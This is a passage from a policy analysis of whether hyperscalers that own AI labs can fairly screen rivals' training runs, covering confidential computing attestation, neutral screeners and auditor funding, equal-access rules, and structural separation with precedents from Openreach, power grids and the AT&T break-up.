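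1. The regulator publishes a small reporting program that counts operations and can output only whether the total has passed a threshold. The developer installs it alongside its own training software.
2. The provider's machine loads both into a protected area of memory, which the processor encrypts. The processor also calculates a fingerprint of the reporting program, a number that changes if anyone alters the program.
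3. The processor opens encrypted connections to the accelerators. Each accelerator holds a secret key that its manufacturer installed.
4. A verifier sends the machine a random number. The chips return a signed report, called an attestation, containing the fingerprint, their security settings and that number, which shows that the report is new.
5. The verifier checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates and the fingerprint against the published program. If everything matches, the developer releases the keys that unlock its data and the training run begins.
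6. The reporting program sends signed answers during the run, and the verifier combines the answers from all the machines.

The provider would then have no reason to measure a rival's utilisation. Commercial products already perform steps 2 to 5 for ordinary workloads, but nobody appears to have demonstrated the whole check on a frontier training run. One obstacle is that Nvidia's H100 switches off its performance counters in full confidential mode, because an outsider could use them to spy on the workload. The reporting program would need another reliable way to count.

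If the provider ran the verifier, the developer's code would be safer, but the public would still have to trust what the provider said about its own lab. An outside verifier could check reports from Nvidia's chips against Nvidia's certificates. But Anthropic also uses accelerators designed by Google and Amazon, and with those chips the company being checked might control the keys that sign the reports.

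### Speed, scale and attacks

On a single chip, confidential mode now causes only a small slowdown. Researchers at ETH Zurich and elsewhere reported in 2025 that it reduced an H100's output by 4% to 8% when the chip was running language models, and by less with larger batches. If it slowed training by 5%, a 90-day run on 50,000 accelerators would take almost five days longer and cost about $14 million more at the rent assumed earlier.

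Training on many chips is harder because the chips constantly exchange results, and the system has to encrypt every exchange. In January 2025, researchers at the University of Southern California found that each training step on four protected GPUs took eight times as long as normal on average, and more than 40 times as long in the worst case. At the average slowdown, a 90-day run would take about two years.

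Newer hardware should reduce this penalty. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can encrypt the fast links between GPUs, and the company reports almost no loss of speed. In January 2026 it announced Vera Rubin NVL72, a system that extends the protection across a rack of 72 GPUs. A cluster of 50,000 GPUs would still need about 700 such racks, with protection for the traffic between them, and Nvidia's figures do not measure the loss of speed at that scale.

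Security is a more serious problem because the provider has the machines in its building. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company published an attack called TEE.fail. With equipment costing less than $1,000, they placed a probe between a server's processor and its memory and extracted the keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations. They could then forge attestations and make an unprotected Nvidia GPU workload appear to be protected. On AMD processors, they extracted secret keys from software running inside the protected area, but not the attestation keys. Intel and AMD don't promise to stop attacks by someone with physical access to the machine.

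That limit is reasonable for most cloud customers, who trust the provider not to tamper with its own servers. Here the provider has a reason to tamper, either to read a rival's code or to forge a clean report for its own lab. Some attacks don't require opening the machine. In January 2026, researchers at Germany's CISPA security centre described StackWarp, a flaw in AMD processors that let whoever controlled the host machine interfere with a protected workload. AMD has issued fixes, so a verifier would also need to check that the provider had installed them.

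Seals, cameras and surprise inspections could make physical tampering riskier. A provider would also have to tamper with many machines to falsify the total for a run on 50,000 chips, so more people would know about it. Stealing a rival's code or weights might require access to far fewer machines, though.

### What encryption leaves visible

Confidential computing would hide the developer's code, data and weights, and some of the detailed signals from inside each chip. The provider would still know how many accelerators the developer rents, when it starts and stops using them, how much power they draw, and which machines exchange data. Encryption wouldn't block Jiang and colleagues' method of reconstructing training steps from network traffic, or Gargiulo and Kulp's method of identifying training from a power cable, although it might make the patterns less clear.

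A developer could disguise some of these patterns by sending meaningless traffic or keeping idle chips busy, but it would have to pay for the extra computing power. Even if the hardware worked perfectly, the firewall would therefore still have to hide the schedule, scale and interruptions of a rival's training runs from the company's own AI lab.

### What a firewall leaves in place

A provider can obstruct a rival without knowing its secrets. In the earlier worked example, a provider with no stake in the developer gained $1 billion by cutting it off. All of that gain came from the customers the developer lost, so a firewall wouldn't have changed any of the figures.

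The head of compliance would still decide whether to pause a flagged workload while working for a company that might profit from the pause. A chief executive could influence those decisions without seeing a file, by giving the compliance unit too few staff, so that reviews took six weeks instead of two, or by telling it to suspend workloads first whenever it had doubts. These policies would formally apply to everyone, but the in-house lab would suffer less if its managers knew about the delays in advance and could plan for them.

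The shared owner would still have a reason to be lenient with its own lab. A compliance officer who reported an unannounced Gemini training run would expose her employer to penalties and delay one of its main products. The firewall might protect her from pressure by the Gemini team, but not from pressure by the executives who supervise both her and the team.

Besides requiring information barriers, the energy regulator's standards make a transmission company process all similar requests "in the same manner and within the same period of time". They exempt grid operators that are already independent. For the cloud, Ramzanali puts separate ownership and neutrality rules first among his proposals.

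## Could a neutral body do the screening or audit it?

A firewall may keep a rival's data away from a cloud company's own lab, but the company still decides whether the rival's training run can continue. A neutral body could make that decision instead, or check it afterwards. The neutral body would depend on the company to supply readings and switch workloads off, so any neutral design still needs a firewall. It also needs a way to check the readings, because the company could send misleading data about a rival or about its own lab.

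### Four designs

A government agency could do the screening itself. Developers would report their training runs to the agency, and it would check their reports against readings from the providers. The government could instead license private companies as accredited screeners to examine the same evidence. Cloud companies could also set up an industry body with its own staff and rules, under a regulator's supervision. American stockbrokers have such a body, FINRA, whose rules need the SEC's approval. Or the provider could keep screening its customers while an outside auditor checked its decisions.

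| Design | Who sees the developer's data | Who decides | Who pays | Who is liable for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Agency | Agency | Taxpayers or a levy | Government, within narrow limits |
| Accredited screener | Screener, and the agency if needed | Screener recommends, agency orders | Developer, provider or a common fund | Screener, unless the law shields it |
| Industry body | The body's staff | A panel, with appeal to the regulator | Member companies | The body |
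| Audited provider | Provider, then auditor | Provider | Provider or a common fund | Provider |

In all four, the provider still sees its own meters.

### One mismatch, four deciders

In the earlier example, a developer rents 50,000 H100s from a hyperscaler for 60 days and trains with 16-bit numbers. The law requires it to notify the government before a run passes 10^26 operations. It declares 30% utilisation, which comes to about 7.7 × 10^25 operations, so it does not notify the government. On day 40, the power readings suggest that the chips have been running at 45%. If so, the run has already used all the operations the developer declared, and it will pass the threshold on about day 52.

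The developer may be hiding a larger run or testing other models on the same chips, or the estimate from the power readings may be wrong. Someone has twelve days to find out which, and each day of a pause wastes $3 million in rent at the price assumed earlier.

If an agency decides, the developer can explain its methods to officials instead of a competitor. But the agency needs engineers who can finish the review in twelve days, and the law has to specify what happens if they don't. If the workload continues by default, a slow agency lets violations through, but if it stops, the agency's backlog delays the developer's work. A court could overturn an unjustified pause, but American law largely protects the government from paying damages for decisions that involve judgment.

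An accredited screener might find engineers faster than a government, since it can pay more. Its decisions would depend partly on what people could sue it for. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would create licensed verifiers for AI models, gives them immunity from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they have assessed. The immunity doesn't seem to cover lawsuits from developers over runs that a verifier wrongly stopped. A screener with the same protection would face more legal risk from stopping a safe run than from missing a dangerous one, so it would have a reason to be lenient. The bill partly corrects for this by making the government revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had warned of the problem.

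An industry body would have the technical expertise, but most of its experts would come from companies with a stake in the outcome. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX would probably provide much of its funding. It might be hard to fill a panel that excluded everyone from companies that host, own or compete with the developer.

Such a body can act against its members' competitors, as North Carolina's dental board did. Practising dentists controlled the board, which told non-dentists, who often charged less, to stop offering teeth whitening. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that such a board is exempt from federal antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. For the training run, active supervision would require a regulator who could reverse the panel's decision before day 52. That regulator would need most of the skills that the industry body was supposed to supply.

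The audited provider can act fastest because it has the readings and the engineers on day 40, but it also competes with the developer. An auditor who arrives six months later may find that a two-week pause was unjustified, but by then the developer has lost $42 million in rent and perhaps missed its launch date. The audit can deter future unfair pauses, particularly if the auditor also sees how the provider treated its own lab. A law could do more by limiting pauses to three days unless the auditor agrees to a longer one. That would limit the lost rent in this example to $9 million.

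The example also has a simpler solution. Because the rule requires only notification, the developer could notify the government on day 41, without admitting anything, and continue training while someone checks the figures. A pause would be necessary only if the law required permission for large runs. A neutral body would then matter much more, because each day of doubt would harm one side or the other.

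### How DNA companies check orders without revealing them

Companies that make DNA to order have a similar problem. A customer sends a sequence of letters, and the company has to find out whether it could help someone build a dangerous virus. The sequence may be a trade secret. The list of dangerous sequences is sensitive too, since it could guide an attacker. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, describe SecureDNA, a free system that keeps the order from the screener and the list from the company. It works like this:

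1. The company's software cuts the order into short overlapping pieces, some only 30 letters long.
2. It disguises each piece with a random number that only the company knows, and sends the result to several key servers.
3. Each server applies its share of a secret key. With five servers, for example, any three can do the job together, while two would learn nothing about the key.
4. The company combines the replies and removes its random number. This leaves a hash, a code that the same piece always produces under the same key.
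5. The company sends the hashes to a database that holds only the hashes of dangerous pieces. The database looks for exact matches and answers "accepted", "alert" or "denied".
6. The database also returns a signed, dated receipt, which shows how many pieces it checked and against which version of the list.

Small numbers can illustrate the disguise. Suppose a piece of DNA corresponds to the number 2, the company's random number is 3, and the secret key is 2. The company sends 2³, or 8. The server squares it and returns 64. The company takes the cube root and gets 4, which is 2², the piece with the key applied. The company gets this result without seeing the key or showing the server the 2. Anyone could undo this example, so real systems use a kind of arithmetic in which working backwards is practically impossible.

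Baum and colleagues tested SecureDNA on 67 million letters of DNA from real customer orders. More than 99% of the sequences passed, and every gene the system rejected was closely related to the hazard it matched. The prototype cost about $8,000 a year to run.

A screening scheme for AI could use similar receipts. If a provider's system issued one whenever it opened or closed a review, outsiders could see how long each customer had waited without seeing any customer's data. SecureDNA's exemption tokens might also work for AI. A laboratory with permission to study a dangerous virus attaches a token signed by its biosafety officer to its order, and the system lets the order through. An agency could approve a training run in private and give the developer a signed token for a cluster of a certain size. The provider would check the signature without needing to know what the run was for.

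SecureDNA's way of keeping orders secret is poorly suited to AI. It hides the order from the screener, but the company making the DNA still reads it. In AI, the cloud company is in the DNA maker's position, and it competes with the customer. The method would keep a rival's secrets from the neutral body, which has little use for them, while the cloud company would still see as much as it does now. Hiding more from the cloud company would require confidential computing.

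DNA screening also looks for exact matches with a list, and nobody has a list of forbidden training runs. Deciding whether a power reading fits a declaration involves estimates and error rates. A DNA company can check an order in seconds before making anything, whereas a training run can change in its second month.

SecureDNA also assumes that the company using it is honest. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues point out in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025) that someone with bad intentions could order from a company that doesn't screen, or buy a synthesis machine for less than $50,000. A hyperscaler could likewise leave its own lab's runs out of any system that relied on it to submit them.

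Sherman and colleagues also found that SecureDNA's database and key servers couldn't tell which company they were dealing with. An attacker who got a company to connect to a corrupted server could pose as that company and get around the query limits that protect the list. SecureDNA fixed this in a later version. Well-known cryptographers had designed the system and proved its mathematics sound, but the flaw was in the engineering around it. A neutral body for AI would also need outside security tests, even if its design looked good on paper.

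### Who should pay the checker?

A neutral body doesn't stay neutral for long if it depends on one side for its income. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Starting in 1996, the state required highly polluting plants to submit an annual audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw their licences for filing false reports, but plants still looked for lenient auditors. Plants that reported a price paid 24,000 rupees on average, then about $480, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

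Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's regulator. They studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, and randomly chose about half of them for new rules over two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough for the measurements and a small profit.
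- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, the fund paid more to auditors whose readings were close to the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from better auditors. In response, plants cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

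Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts support each other. Back-checks do little if a plant can still reward a lenient auditor with more work, and a plant can bribe even a well-paid auditor if nobody repeats the measurements.

Research on credit-rating agencies points the same way, although it relies on comparisons rather than an experiment. Companies that issue bonds usually pay the agencies that rate those bonds. Duflo and colleagues cite a study in which Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex bundles of debt more accurately than the team closer to the business side, and that the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. In another study they cite, Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one that charged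 issuers and one that charged investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

Cloud screening complicates the funding of audits because either the developer or the hyperscaler might pay. An auditor paid by the developer has a reason to overlook its violations, while one paid by the hyperscaler has a reason to approve whatever the hyperscaler did, including pausing a rival unfairly or clearing the in-house lab quickly. Only a common fund avoids both problems. The 60-day run in the example costs $180 million in rent, so a 1% levy would raise $1.8 million, enough to pay several reviewers for the whole run.

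Randomly assigning auditors would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, which had dozens of audit firms. AI might have three or four qualified verifiers, and their engineers could all hope for a job at Google or Anthropic. Back-checks would be easier, because a second team could re-examine stored readings without a site visit. At Gujarat's rate of 20%, an auditor who filed five false reports would have a 67% chance of having at least one of them checked (1 − 0.8^5). With so few frontier runs each year, a regulator could check them all.

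### Staff, theft and state power

Agencies may lack people who understand training runs. Egan and Heim wanted the Commerce Department to build the capacity to design, run and enforce their scheme, and Heim and colleagues proposed a central authority in the same department. American legislators have looked to private verifiers instead. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), explaining a draft law, described private organisations as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator".

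Finding engineers with the right skills may be harder than finding enough staff. In the earlier invented example, a classifier flagged about 19 of 200 large workloads a year. If each flag took two engineers two weeks, they would take about 76 weeks of work a year, less than two full-time jobs. The agency would need more people than that, because each flag would be urgent and several could arrive at once. But it could manage with a small team if it paid enough to compete with AI companies for engineers. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, a law firm's summary of the same draft, says the draft would authorise $100 million a year, much more than such a team would cost.

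A central store of every developer's schedules, cluster sizes and explanations would attract spies. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. The agency would then hold much less, but the provider would decide what looked suspicious, which would bring back the conflict of interest.

A better option might be to collect everything but make it hard to open. Baum and colleagues suggest storing encrypted records of DNA orders and dividing the keys among trusted parties, who would release them only after a catastrophe. For AI, the provider could automatically encrypt all its readings and send them to an archive that opens only if the agency and an independent trustee both agree, so a thief would have to compromise both. The agency would still need some unencrypted figures, such as running totals, to know which file to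 open.

State screening also shifts leverage from cloud companies to governments. An official who disliked a developer could delay its run as easily as a competitor could. Heim and colleagues expect countries to be tempted to misuse whatever access they get. They note that Chinese law requires companies to assist the intelligence services, and that in 2022 the United States used surveillance orders to obtain data from at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts. They also see advantages in having one department both promote the AI industry and manage its risks. But a French developer that rents machines from Microsoft might worry about giving its plans to a department whose job includes helping American companies. For such cases, Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report to the customer's own government if it is an ally.

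The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, with some safeguards against abuse by officials. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court. These protections are stronger than those a cloud contract usually gives a customer, but 45 idle days would still cost a developer $135 million in rent for 50,000 chips. A mismatch in operation counts, like the one in the example, would not by itself justify a suspension.

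### Do the current proposals cover cloud companies?

The main American proposals from 2026 deal with AI developers and their models. None appears to give an independent body the job of screening cloud customers or checking how a provider screens them.

The most detailed is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July after publishing the earlier draft in June. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred it to committees on 23 July. The bill would require the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to retain a government-licensed "independent verification organization". The verifier would examine how the developer controls catastrophic risks and report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. If it found an imminent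 catastrophic risk, it would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

Gujarat's experience suggests that letting each developer choose its own verifier is a weakness in this plan, even though the bill requires verifiers to prove their independence from the AI industry and disclose their funding. The government could order extra assessments to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings, which resembles a back-check, but it would not have to do so regularly or at random. Congress's auditors would report each year on whether the verifiers were really independent.

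AI companies' proposals differ on this point. Anthropic's (2026) framework for advanced AI would make developers answer to a government agency that can act on what they report. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says developers should engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Anthropic also wants pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators, while OpenAI would let developers retain their own auditors. Fathom developed the verification model and campaigns for it, so it has an interest in describing the companies as converging on its idea.

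Several states have also taken up independent verification. Fathom (2026) reported in April that Virginia had ordered a study of independent verifiers. Connecticut's legislature later passed a voluntary pilot in which verifiers would test AI products, according to Fathom. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* reports that California's legislature has passed a verification bill, which also concerns the safeguards on AI systems.

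The FRONTIER Act might still reach cloud companies indirectly. A developer would have to give its verifier all information reasonably necessary for the assessment. For Google, which trains Gemini in its own data centres, that could include power and traffic records. Anthropic could hand over its cloud bills, but it couldn't make Amazon release the raw readings. An emergency order would also bind anyone who knew of it and acted "in concert or participation with" the developer. That might include a cloud provider that kept a suspended run going. A provider that stopped the run would be carrying out a government order rather than making its own judgment.

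But no verifier would examine whether a provider had treated a rival fairly, because the bill gives providers no screening duty for verifiers to audit. If Congress later created such a duty, it could extend the verifiers' right of access to cover the provider's meters and review records.

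## Would equal-access rules or separation remove the conflict?

Even if a neutral body judges a rival's training run, the cloud company still owns the machines and may profit from a delay. Access rules would limit what the company may do to its customers. Functional separation would give the cloud business its own managers and let it make its own decisions. Structural separation would prohibit anyone from owning both a cloud business and an AI lab. The stronger remedies remove more of the motive to obstruct rivals, but they cost more and take longer. They also do less than one might expect to prevent leniency towards the company's own lab.

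### An access rule, drafted and tested

An access rule for screening could be quite short:

1. The provider publishes the criteria on which it approves, questions or refuses workloads, and uses no others.
2. It decides within five days of receiving a customer's declaration. It may ask for more information once, in a single list, which adds at most three days.
3. If it misses the deadline, the customer gets access. Only the regulator can extend the time.
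4. If it refuses or pauses a workload, it gives written reasons that name the criterion and the measurement behind the decision.
5. The customer can appeal to the regulator, which decides within three days. A workload that is already running continues meanwhile, unless the regulator orders a stop.
6. The provider puts its own lab's runs, and those of any lab it part-owns, through the same checks.

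Suppose a rival has reserved 50,000 accelerators, and each idle day costs it $3 million at the rent assumed earlier. If the provider sends its questions one at a time and takes six weeks, the delay costs the rival $126 million. Under the rule, the longest wait is 11 days including an appeal, which costs $33 million. The rival can avoid even that cost by submitting its declaration two weeks before the machines are ready.

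The automatic approval could let a dangerous run start because the provider was short of staff. That risk is tolerable if the regulator can order the run stopped later, since 11 days is only about 12% of a 90-day run.

The rule wouldn't prevent slow deliveries, though. A provider could approve a rival's file in two days and then deliver the chips two months late. According to Ramzanali, the FTC's staff found that one hyperscaler had given a startup lower priority for scarce chips to serve a large AI partner, and it didn't need a compliance check to do so.

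An access rule would therefore have to cover how cloud companies allocate scarce machines as well. Ramzanali's draft bill would bar them from favouring their own units or partners when supply is limited, and would make them publish their policies on refusing service and setting priorities. It would also require equal access, prices and quality for "similarly situated" users, including the provider's own businesses. Most disputes would probably be about what that phrase means, because a provider could argue that no startup is in the same situation as a lab that has booked half a million chips for seven years. The bill would weaken that argument by banning discounts for large or committed purchases. But the ban would also give customers less reason to commit to using a data centre, which would make it harder for cloud companies to borrow the money to build one.

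### The same rule and the provider's own lab

Suppose Google plans a Gemini run that needs approval. Its compliance unit receives the declaration and does nothing, and after five days clause 3 gives Google's lab access. The deadline protects rivals from a hostile provider, but it also lets a provider approve its own lab's run by staying silent. Nobody would appeal, because the lab is satisfied and its competitors don't know about the run.

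Clause 6 therefore needs a different default. In-house declarations could go directly to the regulator, and the lab would have to wait for an answer. The lab might sometimes wait longer than a rival, but that would give Google a reason to want a well-staffed regulator. The regulator would also need readings from Google's data centres, because otherwise the lab could avoid the procedure by not declaring the run.

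### How fast are appeals in practice?

*The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (Khan, 2019), by a legal scholar who later chaired the FTC, examines a similar scheme for American cable television. A channel that thinks a cable company has favoured the company's own channels can complain to a special tribunal. It must show that it resembles the favoured channel, that it got worse treatment because the cable company didn't own it, and that this seriously harmed its ability to compete. The tribunal takes about half as long as a federal court does with a monopolisation claim.

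Even a process that takes half as long can be very slow. In June 2011 Bloomberg complained to the telecoms regulator that Comcast had placed its channel away from other news channels, despite a promise Comcast had made when it bought NBC. The regulator took more than two years to reach a final decision. An AI developer that waited that long for a cluster would have missed at least one generation of models. The draft rule avoids some of this delay because it requires the provider to justify a refusal, rather than requiring the customer to prove discrimination.

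Khan doubts that complaints alone can protect businesses that depend on a dominant platform. Many can't detect subtle discrimination or afford to fight it, and they may fear retaliation. Frontier developers are much richer than the merchants who sell through Amazon, so the cost of a case matters less to them. Retaliation is a more serious worry for a developer whose contracts with the supplier it would complain about run into the 2030s.

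### Independent operators on the power grid

American electricity companies traditionally owned both power stations and the lines that carried the power. In 1996 the federal energy regulator ordered them to carry competitors' power on the same terms as their own, and its Standards of Conduct required them to separate the staff who ran the lines from the staff who sold power. Complaints continued, and in 1999 the regulator concluded that companies with both businesses still had a reason to favour their own power stations. It also found that it struggled to detect subtle favouritism, for example in a company's estimate of how much room was left on a line. It encouraged the companies to hand control of their lines to independent regional operators.

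The electricity companies still own the lines and collect regulated charges for them. An independent operator decides which power stations run, who can use a crowded line and when a new power station can connect, and it is not allowed to have a financial interest in the companies that trade power. Electricity companies could choose whether to join an operator, and those in much of the Southeast and West stayed out. These operators now cover about two thirds of American electricity demand.

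An operator that owns no power stations gains nothing by favouring one. But nobody had a reliable count of unfair refusals before the change, so it is hard to say how much discrimination fell. Independence also didn't make decisions fast. PJM, the largest operator, had such a backlog of proposed power stations that in 2022 it got approval to pause new applications while it worked through the old ones.

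An independent operator would allocate Amazon's accelerators among all customers, including Amazon's own lab, and screen their workloads, while Amazon collected the rent. Unlike a neutral screener, the operator could also stop Amazon from moving a rival down the queue.

But accelerators are less interchangeable than electricity. Developers adapt their software to particular chips and reserve clusters before they are built, so the operator would often be carrying out contracts that Amazon had already negotiated. Amazon would also still decide what to build, and it might build much less if somebody else allocated the machines because, unlike the owner of a power line, it would have no regulated return to protect it from a bad investment.

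### How Britain separated Openreach

Britain tried functional separation twice with BT, the former state telephone monopoly, which owned the lines that its broadband competitors needed. In 2005 the regulator, Ofcom, made BT put the lines into a separate division called Openreach, which had to serve competitors on equal terms.

Competition improved, but in 2016 Ofcom found that Openreach still had an incentive to make decisions in BT's interests, according to TelecomTV's *Making digital communications work for everyone*. BT said Ofcom had asserted this without evidence. That November, Ofcom moved to require BT to legally separate Openreach because BT's voluntary offers hadn't met Ofcom's concerns (Ofcom, *Strengthening Openreach’s strategic and operational independence*, 2016).

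BT yielded in March 2017. Openreach became a company with its own board, staff, management and strategy, and with a duty to serve its customers equally, according to Ofcom's *2023 Openreach monitoring report* (2023). BT still owns Openreach. The new arrangements were fully in place by the end of October 2018, thirteen years after the first attempt.

Ofcom's later reports on Openreach are favourable. *Monitoring Openreach’s independence* (2024) says that Ofcom listened to BT's competitors and didn't find enough evidence to open new investigations. The next year's report found only a "low number of breaches of compliance", according to ISPreview's *Ofcom Publishes 2025 UK Report on Openreach’s Independence* (2025). Full-fibre broadband reached 6% of the country in 2018 and about three quarters of homes by 2025.

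These results don't show how much discrimination fell, because Ofcom was counting breaches of the new commitments and had no comparable count from before. Separation also wasn't the only cause of the spread of fibre, since Ofcom kept separate rules on access to BT's network and made Openreach open its ducts and poles to competitors that wanted to lay their own fibre. Still, Ofcom was largely satisfied with the second version of separation, after judging the first inadequate.

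The managers of a cloud company separated in this way would answer only for the cloud's results. In the earlier worked example, a provider with no stake in its rival gained $3 billion by refusing it, from users who switched to the provider's models, and lost $2 billion in rent and trust. The cloud's managers would see only the $2 billion loss, so they would have no commercial reason to refuse the rival. The parent company would still gain $1 billion overall from a refusal, and it could put pressure on the managers through appointments or the budget for new data centres. A separate board makes this pressure harder to apply and easier to notice, but it doesn't remove the parent's motive.

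### The case for splitting cloud from AI

Structural separation would remove that motive by forbidding common ownership. Khan traces such bans through American railways, banks and telephone companies. In 1906, Congress barred railways from carrying most goods they produced themselves, without requiring proof that a particular railway had discriminated. The ban was meant to stop railways that owned coal mines from mistreating other mine owners.

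Khan finds six purposes behind these laws. The two that matter most for screening are removing conflicts of interest and making rules easy to administer. If the provider had nothing to gain from a two-week pause, a regulator wouldn't have to work out whether the pause was honest caution. Khan doubts that functional separation would be enough for dominant platforms, because firewalls need close monitoring and the antitrust agencies have often failed to provide it. She also found that lawmakers usually combined separation with equal-access rules.

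Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) would treat the cloud as a utility that sells computing to everyone, as a power company sells electricity, and keep it separate from the businesses that build AI models. They offer equal-access rules as an alternative but consider separation easier to enforce, because a company violates it simply by owning a forbidden business.

Ramzanali has drafted a law that, one year after it passed, would bar companies that rent out basic computing services from owning, controlling or having a "beneficial interest" in a business that makes AI models or applications. Directors and staff couldn't work for both kinds of company. The ban would also cover ordinary software that customers use over the internet, so Microsoft would have to separate Azure from the online version of Office as well as from its AI models. Ramzanali argues that shareholders needn't lose money, since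 they would exchange one asset for another and investors might value the separate companies more highly.

His argument doesn't depend on screening. He would have Congress complete the 2024 proposal to identify foreign cloud customers, but without the part about reporting large training runs.

### What happened after the AT&T break-up

AT&T's Bell System provided more than 85% of America's local telephone service. It also sold long-distance calls and, through Western Electric, made telephone equipment. Competitors in both businesses needed AT&T's local networks to reach customers. The Justice Department sued in 1974, alleging that AT&T had refused to connect these competitors. Under a settlement, the local networks became seven independent companies on 1 January 1984. They had to give every long-distance company equal access and could not make equipment.

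Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, compared patents in technologies where Bell had been active with patents in similar technologies where it had not. After the break-up, patents by American inventors in Bell's fields rose by 19% relative to the others, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 31%. Bell's own companies filed about 24% fewer patents than they otherwise would have, but no fewer important ones.

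Bell's local companies bought 92% of their equipment from Western Electric in 1982 and 58% in 1986. This suggests that common ownership had led them to favour Western Electric. According to *Long Distance Market Shares* (Zolnierek, Rangos and Eisner, 1999), a report by staff of the telecoms regulator, AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from 90% in 1984 to slightly less than half in 1997.

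The break-up and the equal-access duty began together, so these figures can't show how much each contributed. But Watzinger and Schnitzer point out that regulators had already tried other remedies for decades, and that innovation rose only after the break-up. Cloud customers have more choice than telephone companies had in 1984, so separating the hyperscalers would probably bring smaller gains. It might also take as long as the telephone break-up, which came ten years after the lawsuit and was followed by another twelve years in which a judge supervised the settlement.

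### The case against separation

Google designs its own chips and builds its own models, so the Gemini team can tell the chip designers years in advance what its next models will need, and the designers can warn the team what the next chip will do badly. If Google were split into separate chip and model companies, they would have to arrange this cooperation by contract. The model company might also hesitate to describe its plans to a chip designer that sold to its competitors, and both the chips and the models could be worse as a result.

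Joint design doesn't require common ownership, however. Anthropic has worked with Amazon's engineers on Amazon's Trainium chips while remaining a separate company, though Amazon's large investment in Anthropic may have made both sides more open. Narechania and Sitaraman would let regulators separate only the models, keeping chips and cloud in one company if that made the service better. Chips and data centres could then still be developed under one owner, but models would be developed by a different company.

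Another objection is that only very large companies can pay for AI infrastructure. At its latest quarterly rate, AWS earns about $71 billion a year in operating profit, while Amazon planned $220 billion of capital spending for 2026. Some of that spending goes to warehouses and other businesses, but an independent AWS would probably need to borrow more or build less. AWS earned about 60% of Amazon's operating income when Ramzanali wrote in 2025, so the retail business isn't subsidizing it.

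Separation would be harder for the AI labs. Google can pay for Gemini out of its advertising profits, but a separate Gemini company would have to persuade outside investors to fund it. Anthropic has raised enormous sums as an independent lab, but much of its early money came from Amazon and Google. A strict ban on common ownership would prevent a new lab from raising money that way.

Meyers and Bourreau (2025), in *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI*, think that hyperscalers have on balance helped competition in AI so far. They find that hyperscalers have made it much easier for small developers to enter the market, and they find limited evidence that hyperscalers unduly restricted those developers' choices. They also argue that integrated companies can lower prices and spread new services faster, so authorities should judge practices case by case. Amazon, Microsoft and two telecoms regulators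 supported the project, though none of them is responsible for its conclusions. The argument is a good reason not to break up companies over ordinary commercial dealings, but it is less persuasive where the law has given a company power over its competitors' training runs.

Separation would also make computing more expensive for a lab that now uses its parent's machines at cost, because the lab would have to pay a supplier's profit margin. At AWS's recent margin of about 39%, a supplier charges $100 for machines that cost it $61 to provide, so the lab's bill would rise by about 64%. Independent labs already pay such margins, so competition would become fairer, but some users might pay more.

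### Labs that own their data centres

Separation is hardest to apply where a lab and the cloud's customers share buildings. SpaceX trains Grok at one of the sites where Anthropic rents machines, and Google trains Gemini in its own data centres. Separation would require dividing the chips, power contracts and staff. The telecoms regulator had similar trouble when it tried to separate telephone service from data processing. Khan recounts that its first definition proved unworkable and it had to redefine the boundary.

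Ramzanali exempts private clouds, meaning computers a company uses only for itself. Google could therefore sell its cloud business and keep enough data centres to train Gemini. Google would no longer screen Anthropic's runs, but no cloud company would screen Gemini's either. SpaceX could comply more easily, by ending Anthropic's rental and using the machines for Grok. Anthropic would then lose the access that the law was supposed to protect.

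### Would the equity stakes have to go too?

In the same worked example, with no alternative suppliers, each tie changes a provider's motive. A 10% stake in the rival adds $5 billion to the cost of refusing it, and a provider without its own lab doesn't get the $3 billion from users who switch.

| What the provider owns | Net result of refusing the rival |
|---|---|
| Its own lab and 10% of the rival | −$4 billion |
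| Its own lab only | +$1 billion |
| 10% of the rival only | −$7 billion |
| Neither | −$2 billion |

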